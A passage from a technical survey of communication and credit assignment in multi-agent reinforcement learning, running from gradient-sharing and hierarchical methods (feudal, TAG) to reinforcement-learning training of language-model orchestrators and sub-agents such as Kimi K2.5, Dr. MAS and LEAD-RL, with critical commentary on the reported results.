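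The gradients create a particularly close connection. If agent $i$'s loss $\mathcal{L}_i$ depends on a message $m_j$ from agent $j$, then agent $j$'s parameters $\theta_j$ change according to

$$\frac{\partial \mathcal{L}_i}{\partial \theta_j} = \frac{\partial \mathcal{L}_i}{\partial m_j} \cdot \frac{\partial m_j}{\partial \theta_j}$$

The first factor comes from the receiver and has as many entries as the message. Ten separate machines that all exchange messages would have to return 90 such vectors for every step they train on. In a simulator, this uses no bandwidth. ETCNet's agents send at every step in the first stage of training, so their gates don't reduce communication until later.

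These methods therefore cut communication overhead in use but keep the central trainer and the problems of collecting data and retraining. They can also make agents harder to replace. A new robot from another manufacturer would need the same 16-entry codebook as the other robots in Farooq and Iqbal's team, and would have to use each entry in the same way.

### Saving messages during training

One way to avoid passing gradients is to treat a message as an ordinary action. Zhang and colleagues contrast two methods from 2016, DIAL and RIAL. DIAL passes gradients between agents during central training, while in RIAL each agent learns which message to send by independent Q-learning, just as it learns which way to move. Paolo and colleagues' hierarchy also learns its messages without a central trainer. But when agents learn independently, the problem of messages changing meaning returns. The sender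 also learns only from the rewards that follow, which don't directly show how its message affected the receiver.

Incentives also become harder to set. If each agent has its own reward and is penalized for the messages it sends, a sender lowers its own reward to help the receivers, so agents may learn to send nothing. A shared reward fixes this, but it also depends on every other agent's actions, and the variation they cause can hide the effect of a single message.

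When agents share parameters instead of observations, an event trigger can reduce that traffic too. In *Event-Triggered Gossip for Distributed Learning* (2026), each device sends its model to its neighbours only when the model has changed enough since the last transmission. The method is for distributed learning in general, but it could suit agents that average their critics over a network. If the triggers fired a tenth of the time, the 64-agent ring with 1,000-parameter critics would send about 51 kilobytes a step instead of 512. The convergence proof for such critics covers links that fail at random, but a trigger blocks messages based on what the agents have learned, so the proof wouldn't automatically apply.

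*Cooperative Multi-agent RL with Communication Constraints* instead has agents plan ahead so that they can update many times between exchanges. These updates rely on old data, so they need importance weights, which multiply across partners and can become large. If each of nine partners has raised the probability of some action from 50% to 75%, a record where all nine took it gets a weight of $1.5^9$, or about 38.

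The proposed remedy is to predict where the policies are going. At each exchange, the agents extend their current gradients several updates into the future and collect data with the predicted policies as well. If the prediction for each partner was 73%, the weight is only about 1.3. The method replaces each policy with

$$\tilde\pi_i^{\,t+t'}(a_i) \propto \pi_i^t(a_i)\, \exp\big(\eta\, t'\, \hat\ell_i(a_i)\big)$$

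where $t'$ is the number of updates ahead, $\eta$ the learning rate and $\hat\ell_i(a_i)$ the agent's estimated reward for action $a_i$ against its partners' current policies.

In potential games, the agents reach an $\epsilon$-Nash equilibrium after on the order of $\epsilon^{-3/4}$ exchanges and $\epsilon^{-11/4}$ samples. Cutting the error to a tenth multiplies the number of exchanges by 5.6, compared with 1,000 for the earlier method of Song and colleagues. The number of samples still rises about 560-fold, so each exchange has to carry about a hundred times as much data. Infrequent, large exchanges suit robots that return to a fast connection at a charging station better than robots on a slow link that is always available. Because the agents read from a shared store of everyone's data, they no longer need constant contact, but they still depend on that store.

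## Hierarchies that learn without a central trainer

Most methods for reducing communication still train the whole team centrally. A hierarchy can avoid this if each agent learns only from what passes over its own links, meaning signals from above and reports and rewards from below. Researchers have tried this since the early 2000s. Their designs differ mainly in what an agent sends over a link, which may be the name of a subtask, a goal with a reward attached, or a number with no preset meaning.

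### Coordinating over subtasks

Makar, Mahadevan and Ghavamzadeh introduced cooperative hierarchical reinforcement learning (HRL) in a 2001 paper, and Ghavamzadeh and Mahadevan extended it in *Hierarchical Multiagent Reinforcement Learning* (2004). The hierarchy divides a task into subtasks, and each agent has its own copy of the whole hierarchy. In one example, two robots empty two trash cans, T1 and T2, into a dump. The top (root) task splits into "collect trash at T1" and "collect trash at T2". Each of these splits into navigating, picking up and putting down, and navigating splits into moves such as following a wall. The designer specifies this hierarchy by hand, and each robot learns all its levels at once.

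The designer also marks some tasks as cooperative, usually only the root. When a robot makes a choice there, it takes into account which subtasks its teammates are doing. Everywhere below, it ignores them. For agent $j$, the value of choosing subtask $a^j$ while the others are busy with $a^{-j}$ is

$$Q^j(\text{root}, s, a^{-j}, a^j) = V^j(a^j, s) + C^j(\text{root}, s, a^{-j}, a^j)$$

$V^j$ is the reward the agent expects while doing the subtask, and $C^j$ is the discounted reward it expects afterwards. Suppose $V^j$ is 5 when robot 1 empties T1. $C^j$ might be 4 if robot 2 is busy at T2, but only 1 if robot 2 is also heading for T1, giving totals of 9 and 6. Only $C^j$ has to be learned jointly, because it depends on what robot 2 is doing.

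When an agent finishes a subtask, it announces its next one and starts it immediately, while the others continue theirs. The team therefore needs no central clock, and it needs few messages because a subtask can last many steps. Each agent stores only its own local state and estimates roughly where its teammates are from their current subtasks.

An agent that knows its partner's current subtask faces less non-stationarity, because it no longer has to average over what the partner might be doing. But the partner's speed and later choices still change as the partner learns. Ghavamzadeh and Mahadevan leave open which problems the method solves well in the long run.

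The larger test had four vehicles carrying parts between a warehouse and four machines in a simulated factory. Over five runs, the cooperating vehicles delivered more than vehicles that ignored one another, which often chose the same job and then had to queue. The cooperating vehicles also outperformed three standard industrial rules, such as serving the nearest station first. When they coordinated over navigation as well, they learned much more slowly and did no better. Traffic was one-way, so there was little navigation to coordinate.

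Even when agents coordinate at the top of the hierarchy, the number of joint actions grows exponentially with the number of agents. The four vehicles each choose among eight subtasks, so each vehicle's table at the root needs an entry for each of the $8^3 = 512$ combinations of the other three vehicles' subtasks. With ten vehicles, there would be $8^9$, or about 134 million, combinations.

### Deciding whether to ask

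The basic method treats messages as free. In a second version, COM-Cooperative HRL, an agent about to choose a subtask first decides whether to ask its teammates what they are doing. If each enquiry costs $c$, it asks when

$$Q(\text{root}, s, \text{ask}) - c > Q(\text{root}, s, \text{don't ask})$$

If the agent asks, all the others reply, and it uses the joint values above. Otherwise, it uses values that don't take the others into account.

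Ghavamzadeh and Mahadevan tried this with two taxis on a 5 by 5 grid. With no penalty for messages, the taxis learned more slowly than taxis that always communicated, but eventually performed just as well. As the penalty rose through 1 and 5 to 10, the number of passengers delivered fell towards that of taxis that never coordinated, because the taxis learned to stop asking each other for information.

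Learning when to communicate also increases the number of values each agent must learn. A taxi that ignores the other one must learn 135,895 values, compared with 729,815 for one that always communicates and 934,615 for one that decides whether to communicate. An agent can only ask everybody or nobody. If agents could choose whom to ask, each one in a team of ten would have 511 possible groups to consider. The method penalizes communication but assumes that every reply arrives immediately and intact.

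### Managers that set their workers' rewards

In Ahilan and Dayan's Feudal Multi-agent Hierarchies, the manager and its workers are separate agents. The manager's message to a worker selects that worker's reward function from a list the designer wrote, such as closeness to a particular landmark. The worker can calculate this reward from its own observations, so the manager only has to send the message. Only the manager trains on the reward for the overall task. Every agent runs DDPG, a single-agent actor-critic method for continuous actions, and no critic takes input from the whole team.

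A small game shows why control over rewards helps. Two agents, a manager and a worker, earn 1 if they choose different actions and 0 if they choose the same one. Either can play A while the other plays B, but they have to agree on who plays which. If the manager first rewards the worker for playing A, the worker does best by playing A whatever the manager does, so the manager can safely play B.

The main task extends the earlier one in which a manager sees the target but can't move. There are now up to ten workers, each with its own target. The table gives the average reward per worker at the end of training, where values closer to zero are better. The last column is for an agent that goes to the middle of the landmarks.

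| Workers | Landmarks | Feudal hierarchy | MADDPG | Independent DDPG | Go to the middle |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3 | −6.63 | −6.58 | −14.26 | −17.28 |
| 1 | 6 | −6.91 | −6.69 | −18.10 | −18.95 |
| 1 | 12 | −7.79 | −15.96 | −19.32 | −19.56 |
| 3 | 6 | −7.10 | −11.13 | −18.90 | −18.95 |
| 5 | 6 | −7.17 | −18.47 | −19.73 | −18.95 |
| 10 | 6 | −8.96 | −19.80 | −21.19 | −18.95 |

MADDPG did slightly better than the hierarchy in the two easiest settings, and with three landmarks it converged in less than half the time. Its performance dropped quickly as the settings got harder. With five workers, it did hardly better than going to the middle, while the hierarchy's performance had dropped very little.

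In a second task, three workers had to cover three targets among six landmarks without colliding, and only the manager could tell targets from decoys. The hierarchy covered more than twice as many targets as MADDPG, whose agents collided more than four times as often. When one worker was lighter and faster than the others, the manager learned to send it to the farthest target.

These differences are large, but they don't come from decentralised training alone. The feudal workers' messages have fixed meanings from the start, and each has a reward that depends on its meaning, whereas MADDPG's agents have to invent a code and learn to read it at the same time. This suggests that fixed meanings and separate rewards can make up for the lack of a central critic, at least when the designer knows in advance which goals are useful.

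The experiments also suggest that a manager can learn despite stale records. A run of 100,000 episodes of 25 steps produces 2.5 million records, and the replay buffer had room for ten million. The manager therefore kept every record of its untrained workers until the end of the run, yet it still learned to assign the targets correctly. The workers' brief head start and the fixed goals probably helped.

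### One call to a level

In the TAME Agent Framework (TAG), Paolo and colleagues drop both the list of goals and the limit of two levels. TAME is the biologist Michael Levin's account of how cells, tissues and brains coordinate. TAG's main software component, *LevelEnv*, wraps a whole level of agents so that it looks like an ordinary environment to the level above. Like the environments in standard benchmarks, it has a `reset` function that starts an episode and a `step` function that takes actions and returns observations and rewards. An algorithm that can learn in such an environment can therefore, in principle, learn at any level.

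In the one-two-four team, suppose the top agent has picked signal 3 for the left middle agent and signal 0 for the right one. It calls `step` on the middle level with these two numbers:

1. The left middle agent reads its signal together with the latest messages from robots 1 and 2. It picks a signal for each of them, say 4 and 1. The right middle agent does the same for robots 3 and 4.
2. The middle level calls `step` on the bottom level with the four signals. Each bottom agent reads its signal and its own observation and picks a move, and the bottom level calls `step` on the arena.
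3. The arena returns four observations and four rewards. Each bottom agent uses its *communication function* to turn these into a message and a reward for the agent above.
4. Each bottom agent stores the signal, the observation, its move and the reward, and runs its own update. The messages and rewards then go up.
5. After the robots have moved twice, the middle agents pass up their own messages and rewards, store their own records and run their own updates.

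In most versions, the reward passed up is the sum of the rewards earned below. If the left pair earned −3 and the right pair −2, the top agent receives −5.

In TAG, no agent reads another's parameters or passes gradients to it, which is a much narrower interface than HIRO or CHER needs. TAG therefore corrects for a changing lower level only by training on fresh data and letting upper levels act less often.

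PPO updates an agent's policy only after collecting 2,048 records. If each agent counts its own decisions toward that total, a run of two million steps gives a bottom agent about 980 rounds of updates, a middle agent 490 and the top agent 240. The upper levels would then both act and learn more slowly, which should help the levels below keep up with them.

### Signals that a robot is free to ignore

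A bottom agent in Simple Spread receives 24 numbers from the arena and a twenty-fifth from the level above, all of which enter the same network. The software doesn't require the agent to act on the signal from above or reward it for doing so, and the agent's reward still comes from the arena. This is why Paolo and colleagues describe a top-down action as changing what the lower agent observes.

A signal can still be useful when robots 1 and 2 are equally close to the same two landmarks, since both may otherwise head for the same one. If the middle agent tends to send 4 to one robot and 1 to the other, each can learn which landmark goes with which number, and they stop colliding.

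In Ahilan and Dayan's hierarchy, the manager's goal defines the worker's reward, so the worker pursues a pointless goal just as it would a good one. A TAG robot can learn to ignore bad signals from its manager. But if a robot has to accept a lower reward of its own for the team's sake, a TAG manager has no way to make up the loss.

To check whether robots used their signals, Paolo and colleagues looked at two of their two-level systems. For each of a robot's moves, they recorded the signal the top agent had sent most often when the robot made that move. This signal stayed the same over many episodes, but it changed from one episode to the next when they compared the robot's moves with signals meant for a different robot.

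This rules out coincidence, but the top agent sees everything the robot sees, so it might send "4" in exactly the situations where the robot would go north anyway. Signals meant for other robots wouldn't reveal this. A better test would be to scramble a trained team's signals and see whether its behaviour gets worse.

### What the experiments found

Paolo and colleagues tested their systems on Simple Spread and on Balance, a task in which four agents work together to keep a package steady and carry it to a goal. They trained each system five times.

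| System | Arrangement | Result in Simple Spread |
|---|---|---|
| Joint PPO | One policy chooses all four moves | Struggled to match the other baselines |
| Independent PPO and MAPPO | Four agents, no hierarchy | About as good as the two-level systems in the end, but slower |
| 2PPO and MAPPO-PPO | One upper agent over four robots | Below the hand-written rule |
| 3PPO and 2MAPPO-PPO | One-two-four | Matched the hand-written rule |
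| 3PPO-comm | One-two-four with learned messages | Worse than with unprocessed messages |

Only the two three-level systems with unprocessed messages matched the hand-written rule. This is a good result, because the rule assigns landmarks with full knowledge of the arena. Paolo and colleagues conclude that deeper hierarchies learn faster and reach better final performance.

The two-level and three-level systems also differed in ways other than depth. In the two-level systems, the top agent sent a new signal at every step. In the three-level ones, the upper agents held each signal for two steps of the level below. Ahilan and Dayan had found that holding a message for one extra step greatly improved their two-level hierarchy, so part of the gain may come from steadier signals. The three-level PPO system also used a smaller clipping range than the two-level one and added an exploration bonus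 and a limit on policy change. Testing a two-level system with the same settings and holding time would have separated these effects from the effect of depth.

In Balance, 3PPO-comm performed best, clearly beating the baselines. Each of its agents compresses what it receives into eight numbers with an *autoencoder*, a pair of small networks trained to pass data through a narrow middle layer and then reconstruct it. The top agent receives 16 numbers for the whole team. Paolo and colleagues take the result as a sign that some tasks need learned communication.

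It is less clear why the same compression hurt in Simple Spread. The autoencoder learns to reconstruct its input and gets no feedback about the task, so it may lose detail about a landmark's position while keeping information the task doesn't need. It also trains alongside the policies, so its code keeps changing, which adds another source of non-stationarity to the upper levels. Paolo and colleagues suggest that future work link the messages to performance.

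### How much is still central

In all versions except 3PPO-comm, an agent's message is everything it has received from below, joined end to end. The top agent of 2PPO therefore reads all four robots' observations, or 96 numbers, and the middle agents of 3PPO don't reduce this. The paper's appendix leaves the 3PPO case unclear, because it lists 32 inputs for the top agent where joined messages would make 96, and lists the same figure for the version with eight-number messages. With 40 robots and 24 numbers each, joined messages would give the top agent 960 inputs, about as many as a central critic.

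An upper agent's choices can also multiply. PPO was built to pick one action, so an upper PPO agent picks one combination of signals for all its subordinates. With five signals for each of four robots, the top agent of 2PPO has 625 options, as many as joint PPO has in Simple Spread. The extra level in 3PPO does help here, because the top agent and both middle agents have only 25 options each. The number of options depends on how many subordinates an agent has, not on the size of the team.

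Keeping groups small in a large team requires many levels, which is a problem when each level acts less often than the one below. If 64 robots were grouped into pairs, those pairs into larger pairs, and so on, there would be six levels above the robots. If each level acted half as often as the one below, the top agent would act once every 64 steps, or twice in a 100-step episode.

MAPPO-PPO and 2MAPPO-PPO also contain a central critic, because they use MAPPO in their upper levels. 3PPO is therefore the only system that matched the hand-written rule without MAPPO.

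Paolo and colleagues say that the hierarchy reduces communication overhead, but they didn't measure it. If agents report only when the agent above is about to decide, 3PPO sends roughly 7,200 numbers upwards over 100 steps with joined messages, or 2,000 with eight-number messages. A full exchange of observations among the four robots would send 28,800. However, the systems they compared it with, independent PPO and MAPPO, send nothing once trained, so the hierarchy's better results in Simple Spread come with extra messages.

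The claim about scale is also untested, since every team had four robots. The experiments didn't include replacing an agent in a trained team, which would be the natural test of loose coupling. TAG fixes the format of a signal but not its meaning, so a new robot would have to learn what its manager's "4" means, whereas a new worker in Ahilan and Dayan's hierarchy could look up the meaning. The experiments included no other hierarchical method, so they don't show which approach performs better.

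No one has proved that a TAG hierarchy converges, and Paolo and colleagues list a proof as future work. The closest result is Manenti and Iannelli's for Feudal Q-learning, in which two levels learn at different speeds and converge to a point that can be interpreted as an equilibrium of a game between them. By contrast, 3PPO has seven PPO agents on three levels, all with the same learning rate.

### Later tests of the same ideas

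The closest thing to a replication comes from another group that modified TAG's code. In *Reinforcement Networks*, Kryzhanovskiy, Glazyrina and colleagues (2025) ran 3PPO and independent PPO on the same two tasks, again with five runs each. 3PPO did much better in Simple Spread, but independent PPO finished ahead in Balance. The group suggests that the hierarchy may interfere with the small, quick corrections that Balance needs.

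The Simple Spread result calls for some caution because independent PPO trained with a quarter of 3PPO's learning rate and without its exploration bonus. The top agent also acted every two steps instead of every four. Even so, the Balance result shows that adding levels doesn't reliably help, and it fits the original finding that the system with learned messages did best there.

Kryzhanovskiy and colleagues then linked the top agent directly to all four robots while keeping the middle agents. In Balance, the new system reached the same final return as independent PPO in about two thirds of the steps, and it trained more smoothly than 3PPO. In Simple Spread, it started slowly but levelled off sooner than 3PPO. However, the top agent now has six subordinates, and with five signals for each it would have to choose among 15,625 combinations.

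Marzi, Alippi and Cini (2025), in *Hierarchical Message-Passing Policies for Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, also examine how to reward workers. Like HAVEN, their method passes the upper level's advantage down to the workers, but each worker gets its own advantage instead of one based on the team's reward. In the hardest version of a foraging task with ten agents, the method earned an average reward of 1,168. When the workers trained on the environment's reward instead, it earned 375, because they looked after themselves and neglected deliveries that would have prolonged the episode for everyone. In an exploration task with up to seven robots, the choice of worker reward made almost no difference.

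That second task also provides a cleaner test of depth than TAG's. The table shows average returns over six runs.

| Robots | Two levels | Three levels, fixed groups | Three levels, groups that follow the robots' positions |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 59 | 51 | 66 |
| 5 | 78 | 80 | 102 |
| 7 | 96 | 82 | 121 |

A third level with fixed groups, like those in TAG, did no better than two levels; the third level helped only when robots could change managers as they moved. Marzi and colleagues also prove that each level's reward is aligned with the overall goal, but the proof assumes the other levels are fixed, whereas in their experiments all levels learn together. All agents on a level also share one policy, so training still pools their data.

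Other recent hierarchies keep the central trainer and decentralise only the execution. In *Hierarchical Multi-agent Reinforcement Learning for Warehouse Robot Coordination under Communication Loss* (2026), each group of robots has a coordinator, and no agent oversees them all. However, one central critic trains both levels on the same team-wide advantage. The coordinators also learn to predict lost messages, which requires the true messages during training. A simulator can supply these, but robots learning during deployment could not receive them over a failed link.

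## Training a language-model orchestrator and its sub-agents

In language-model systems, an orchestrator writes each sub-agent an assignment in ordinary text. The sub-agent searches the web, runs code or works through a problem, then reports back in text. The orchestrator is in the manager's position because what an assignment achieves depends on the sub-agents' policies and changes whenever they learn. Following assignments is less of a difficulty than in a TAG hierarchy, because a language model can follow written instructions before this training begins. But each attempt at a task takes a lot of computation, and often the only reward comes at the end, when a program or another model grades the final answer.

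Most of these systems learn by *group relative policy optimisation* (GRPO), which replaces the critic with a comparison between attempts. The team tries the same question $N$ times, and attempt $i$, with reward $R_i$, receives the advantage

$$A_i = \frac{R_i - \mu}{\sigma}$$

where $\mu$ and $\sigma$ are the mean and standard deviation of the $N$ rewards. If two of eight attempts succeed and earn 1, each success has an advantage of 1.73 and each failure −0.58. Training makes the text from successful attempts more likely and the text from failed ones less likely. If all eight attempts end the same way, every advantage is zero and the team learns nothing from the question.

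In the simplest version, every agent in an attempt receives the same advantage, so the credit assignment problem returns. For example, the algorithm penalises a sub-agent that found the right document if the orchestrator ignored its report.

### Three training regimes

Zhang (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning for LLM-based Multi-Agent Systems through Orchestration Traces*, surveys the field up to May 2026 and describes three regimes:

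- Orchestrator-only training keeps the sub-agents fixed. It is the cheapest regime and the most common in practice.
- Joint training updates the orchestrator and sub-agents together. They share a baseline for the team's reward, but each agent has its own advantage. This tends to be unstable without extra normalisation.
- Separate training gives each role its own policy and learning signal, with a central critic. It is the most flexible regime and takes the most engineering.

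The label "central critic" poorly fits the examples of separate training. Zhang's main example is M-GRPO, a hierarchical form of GRPO, which has no learned critic. Another example, MATPO, uses one model as both orchestrator and sub-agent. Puppeteer trains a central critic but freezes its sub-agents, so Zhang counts it as orchestrator-only.

OpenAI's Codex and Anthropic's Claude Code also delegate to sub-agents. Zhang notes that public documents describe how these products work but not whether their makers train them to coordinate. The clearest public account of a trained orchestrator at large scale concerns Kimi, a family of models from the Chinese company Moonshot AI.

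### How Kimi K2.5 learns to delegate

Kimi Team's *Kimi K2.5* (2026) describes Parallel-Agent Reinforcement Learning, which works as follows:

1. At each stage of a task, the orchestrator either uses a tool itself or creates a group of sub-agents and gives each one an assignment.
2. The sub-agents work in parallel, each with its own separate context. They run on fixed copies of earlier versions of the model.
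3. Their outputs return to the orchestrator as observations, just as the results of a web search would. The algorithm doesn't train on the text the sub-agents wrote.
4. When the task ends, the algorithm computes a reward and updates only the orchestrator.

Because the sub-agents' policies stay fixed, the orchestrator's transition probabilities do too, except when the sub-agents are replaced. Kimi Team start with small sub-agents to save computation and later switch to larger ones, which changes the orchestrator's environment. They say that freezing the sub-agents avoids the instability of training both levels at once and the need to judge each sub-agent from a final answer that may be right or wrong for other reasons.

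The orchestrator's reward for answering task $x$ with $y$ is

$$r = \lambda_1\, r_{\text{parallel}} + \lambda_2\, r_{\text{finish}} + r_{\text{perf}}(x,y)$$

where $r_{\text{perf}}$ measures the quality of the result. With this term alone, the orchestrator may fall into *serial collapse*, where it does everything itself and never learns to delegate. An orchestrator that divides tasks badly at first earns more by working alone, much like a manager that abandons a good goal before its worker can reach it. The term $r_{\text{parallel}}$ counters this by rewarding the creation of sub-agents.

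The orchestrator could collect that bonus by launching sub-agents with nothing useful to do, so the term $r_{\text{finish}}$ rewards completed assignments. Both weights, $\lambda_1$ and $\lambda_2$, fall to zero during training, so the orchestrator eventually trains on task performance alone. Zhang warns that serial collapse can return as the bonuses fade, and recommends reducing them in stages.

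Kimi Team also limit the number of *critical steps*, which measure how long a task takes when sub-agents work in parallel:

$$\text{critical steps} = \sum_{t} \Big( S^{(t)}_{\text{main}} + \max_i S^{(t)}_{\text{sub},i} \Big)$$

Here $S^{(t)}_{\text{main}}$ is the number of steps the orchestrator takes in stage $t$, and $S^{(t)}_{\text{sub},i}$ is the number that sub-agent $i$ takes. If the orchestrator uses one step to launch three sub-agents that take 10, 12 and 40 steps, the stage counts as 41 steps. Splitting the longest assignment into two halves of 20 steps reduces the count to 21, so the limit encourages balanced assignments. It does not penalize total work, because adding another ten-step sub-agent leaves the count at 21.

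The training tasks are too broad for one agent to finish within its step limit, but the prompts contain no instruction for the orchestrator to work in parallel. The table shows the results.

| Test | K2.5 alone | K2.5 with sub-agents |
|---|---|---|
| BrowseComp: find obscure facts on the web | 60.6% | 78.4% |
| WideSearch: collect many items | 72.7% | 79.0% |
| Kimi Team's own test of large tasks | 41.6% | 58.3% |

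On WideSearch, the swarm reached a given score 3 to 4.5 times faster than a single agent, and the advantage grew as the target score rose.

Part of the swarm's gain in accuracy comes from having more room for text. A single K2.5 agent that discarded its history when its context filled up scored 74.9% on BrowseComp, only 3.5 points below the swarm. Kimi Team also designed their own test to favour parallel work. The swarm works well in these comparisons, but they don't include an untrained orchestrator or a jointly trained team, so they can't show how much of the result is due to freezing the sub-agents.

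According to Zhang, the reported maximum rose from 100 sub-agents and 1,500 coordinated steps in Kimi K2.5 to 300 sub-agents and 4,000 steps in its successor, K2.6. K2.6 also previewed coordination with other vendors' agents. Zhang treats these figures as deployment limits, not as evidence of a new training method, and says it is an open problem how well an orchestrator trained with one team size works with another.

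### Other systems with fixed executors

In *E³-ORCH*, Liu, Luo and colleagues (2026) also treat the executors as part of the environment, but they give credit to individual decisions. Their orchestrator proposes a milestone, plans the subtasks to reach it, and assigns each subtask to an executor. During training, the algorithm returns to some of these decisions and tries alternatives, keeping everything that happened before them the same. It then scores each decision by how often the attempts that continue from it succeed.

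A language model can succeed once and fail the next time with the same plan, so a few continuations are weak evidence. If $k$ of $n$ continuations succeed, the performance reward is

$$R_{\text{perf}} = 1 - \frac{B(k+1,\; 2n-k+2)}{B(k+1,\; n-k+1)}$$

where $B$ is the beta function. This is the probability that the decision's true success rate is higher than that of a decision with no successes in $n$ tries. One success in two gives 0.80, while two in four gives 0.92, because the same success rate rests on more evidence. Two further rewards favour cheap decisions and valid plans.

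Across seven benchmarks, E³-ORCH beat the strongest competing method by 0.7 to 3.8 points. The trained orchestrator also worked with executors introduced only at test time. This loose coupling is useful because an orchestrator that relies on descriptions of its executors does not need retraining whenever one changes.

Li, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *DynaFlow*, train the main agent by imitation, without reinforcement learning. The agent learns to imitate a stronger model that writes short programs to coordinate fixed sub-agents. They train it on 2,257 examples, then continue training on 712 that show good coordination. This second set excludes, for instance, programs that tell a checking agent which answer to expect.

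Training the main agent raised accuracy on 688 questions from 75.9% to 88.1% when it had to delegate, with the same sub-agents and tools. When it could choose whether to delegate, it scored 87.9% and answered 47% of the questions without sub-agents. Li and colleagues also report a lead of 10.9 points over the best competing method, but that method had no web search. The comparison between the trained and untrained main agents is fairer, and it shows that better delegation can help a lot even if the sub-agents never improve.

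### What freezing rules out

Wu, Liu and colleagues (2026) object in *From Delegation to Coordination* that frozen sub-agents can't improve or adapt to the orchestrator.

Their other objection is that the same model often fills both roles after training, so an orchestrator trained with older sub-agents has to work with newer ones. Kimi's sub-agents ran on earlier checkpoints in training and on K2.5 in the tests. The newer sub-agents may well be better, but the orchestrator's environment still changes at deployment.

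In experiments with HIRO's simulated ant, freezing the worker helped in a simple task and hurt in harder ones, which supports the concern about adaptation. But engineers sometimes have to leave a sub-agent frozen. If it is another company's model, they usually can't update its weights and can only train the orchestrator to use it well.

### A separate scale for each agent

Joint training lets the sub-agents improve, but the orchestrator then changes at the same time as they do. *Dr. MAS* (Feng, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) identifies a further source of instability in GRPO. GRPO normalizes rewards with one mean and one standard deviation for the whole team, although some agents take part mainly in attempts that are going badly.

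Let $\mu_k$ and $\sigma_k$ be the mean and standard deviation of the reward over the steps where agent $k$ acts. Apart from a correction term that is usually much smaller, the average squared size of that agent's gradient is proportional to

$$\frac{\sigma_k^2 + (\mu_k - \mu)^2}{\sigma^2}$$

Suppose nine of ten attempts succeed, and a search agent acts in only two of them, once in a success and once in the failure. The team's mean is 0.9 and its standard deviation is 0.3, so the search agent's advantages are 0.33 and −3, and the factor above is about 4.6. Dr. MAS instead uses the agent's own mean and standard deviation, both 0.5 here, so the advantages become 1 and −1 and the factor becomes 1.

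This change keeps the agents' updates similar in size, but every agent still trains on the team's result. It also has no effect if every agent acts exactly once in every attempt, because each agent's mean and standard deviation then equal the team's.

Feng and colleagues tested the method on seven question-answering datasets. A verifier decides whether the team needs more evidence, then calls either a search agent or an answer agent. The table shows average accuracy with a 7-billion-parameter model.

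| Arrangement | Plain GRPO | Dr. MAS |
|---|---|---|
| Single agent | 42.1% | – |
| Team sharing one set of weights | 41.5% | 42.5% |
| Team with separate weights | 28.0% | 43.8% |

The team that scored 28.0% had learned never to call its search agent. Feng and colleagues attribute this to large gradients. They plotted the gradients for a smaller model, where plain GRPO produced frequent spikes and Dr. MAS largely removed them.

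The reported gain of 15.2% on search tasks is a relative improvement, averaged over two model sizes and both ways of handling weights. Most of it comes from the team that collapsed. Without that team, the gain is about 5%, close to the 5.6% gain on mathematics. Per-agent normalisation therefore seems most useful as protection against a failed run. Even the best 7-billion-parameter team beat a single agent by only 1.7 points.

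### Filtering the credit for each report

Wu and colleagues address the credit that Dr. MAS leaves undivided. In their method, LEAD-RL, the orchestrator and sub-agents share one set of weights and train on the same attempts. The orchestrator receives the team's advantage $A$ as usual. For the sub-agents, another language model first labels each report as helpful, neutral or harmful. Sub-agent $i$ then receives

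$$A_i = \frac{w}{n} \times \begin{cases} \max(A, 0) & \text{if its report was helpful} \\ A & \text{if neutral} \\ \min(A, 0) & \text{if harmful} \end{cases}$$

Here $n$ is the number of sub-agents that still have non-zero credit, and $w$ is a weight that changes during training. If the team fails with an advantage of −0.6 after one report of each kind, the helpful sub-agent receives no penalty and the other two receive $-0.3w$ each. The labels only stop the team's result from rewarding harmful reports or penalising helpful ones, and never add a reward of their own.

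The judge sees the correct answer and the evidence the sub-agent found, but not the orchestrator's final answer. A report that correctly rules out a plausible wrong answer can therefore count as helpful even if the team fails. If the judge's confidence is below 0.8, the report counts as neutral.

Wu and colleagues compared four versions on BrowseComp. All the reinforcement learning started from the same model, which had already learned from demonstrations.

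| Training | Accuracy | Helpful reports | Harmful reports | Critical steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Demonstrations only | 72.5% | 27.1% | 12.9% | 403 |
| Orchestrator only | 70.4% | 27.4% | 11.2% | 422 |
| Joint, same credit for all | 71.0% | 21.2% | 13.8% | 323 |
| LEAD-RL | 73.5% | 31.5% | 9.9% | 244 |

Both simpler kinds of reinforcement learning produced models that performed worse than the starting model. When every agent received the same credit, the share of helpful reports also fell, as one would expect if the algorithm often penalised good work. When only the orchestrator was trained, that share barely changed, which fits the objection that frozen sub-agents can't improve.

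The differences in accuracy are small, however. BrowseComp has 1,266 questions, so each accuracy figure has a standard error of about 1.2 points. LEAD-RL's one-point gain over the starting model could be chance, and so could the gap between orchestrator-only and ordinary joint training. The 39% fall in critical steps is much larger and came without any reward for speed. The figures for helpful reports are weaker evidence because they come from the same judge that guided training.

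Most of the improvement over the untrained model came before reinforcement learning. That model scored 58.0% with sub-agents, and training on demonstrations alone raised this to 72.5%. Delegation helped only after training. The untrained model did slightly worse with sub-agents than without, whereas the fully trained model scored 66.5% without them and 73.5% with them.

### A frozen teacher for the searchers

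LEAD-RL gives one label to a whole report, which may follow dozens of searches. Sun, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *MultiAgent-OPD*, give feedback on every token a sub-agent writes. Their team has a leader that assigns subtasks, searchers that gather evidence, and an answerer, all sharing the weights of a 4-billion-parameter model. Training has two stages:

1. A simpler team, with one searcher and one answerer, learns from correct answers and a small bonus for searching. Sun and colleagues then freeze this model as the *teacher*.
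2. The full team trains from the original model. The leader and answerer learn by GRPO, with separate normalisation for each role, as in Dr. MAS. The searchers learn from the teacher.

When a searcher writes token $a$ after history $h$, its advantage is

$$A = 0.01\, \log \frac{\pi_T(a \mid h)}{\pi_{\text{old}}(a \mid h)}$$

where $\pi_T$ is the teacher's policy and $\pi_{\text{old}}$ the policy that produced the token. If the teacher would have written the token with probability 0.4 and the searcher's own probability was 0.2, the advantage is positive and training makes the token more likely. This signal is available even when every attempt fails, whereas GRPO would then give no signal at all.

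The teacher also removes one source of non-stationarity. As the leader learns, it sends different subtasks, but the teacher's preferences in any given situation stay the same. But the searchers learn to imitate the teacher, including its mistakes. The teacher was also trained on whole questions, so it may be less reliable on subtasks.

The table shows the average score over seven question-answering datasets for different ways of training the searchers.

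| Signal for the searchers | Score |
|---|---|
| Trained teacher | 38.7% |
| Team reward and a language model's scores for their reports | 34.6% |
| No direct signal | 29.8% |
| Untrained model as teacher | 29.5% |
| Final-answer reward only | 17.8% |
| No training for any agent | 28.6% |

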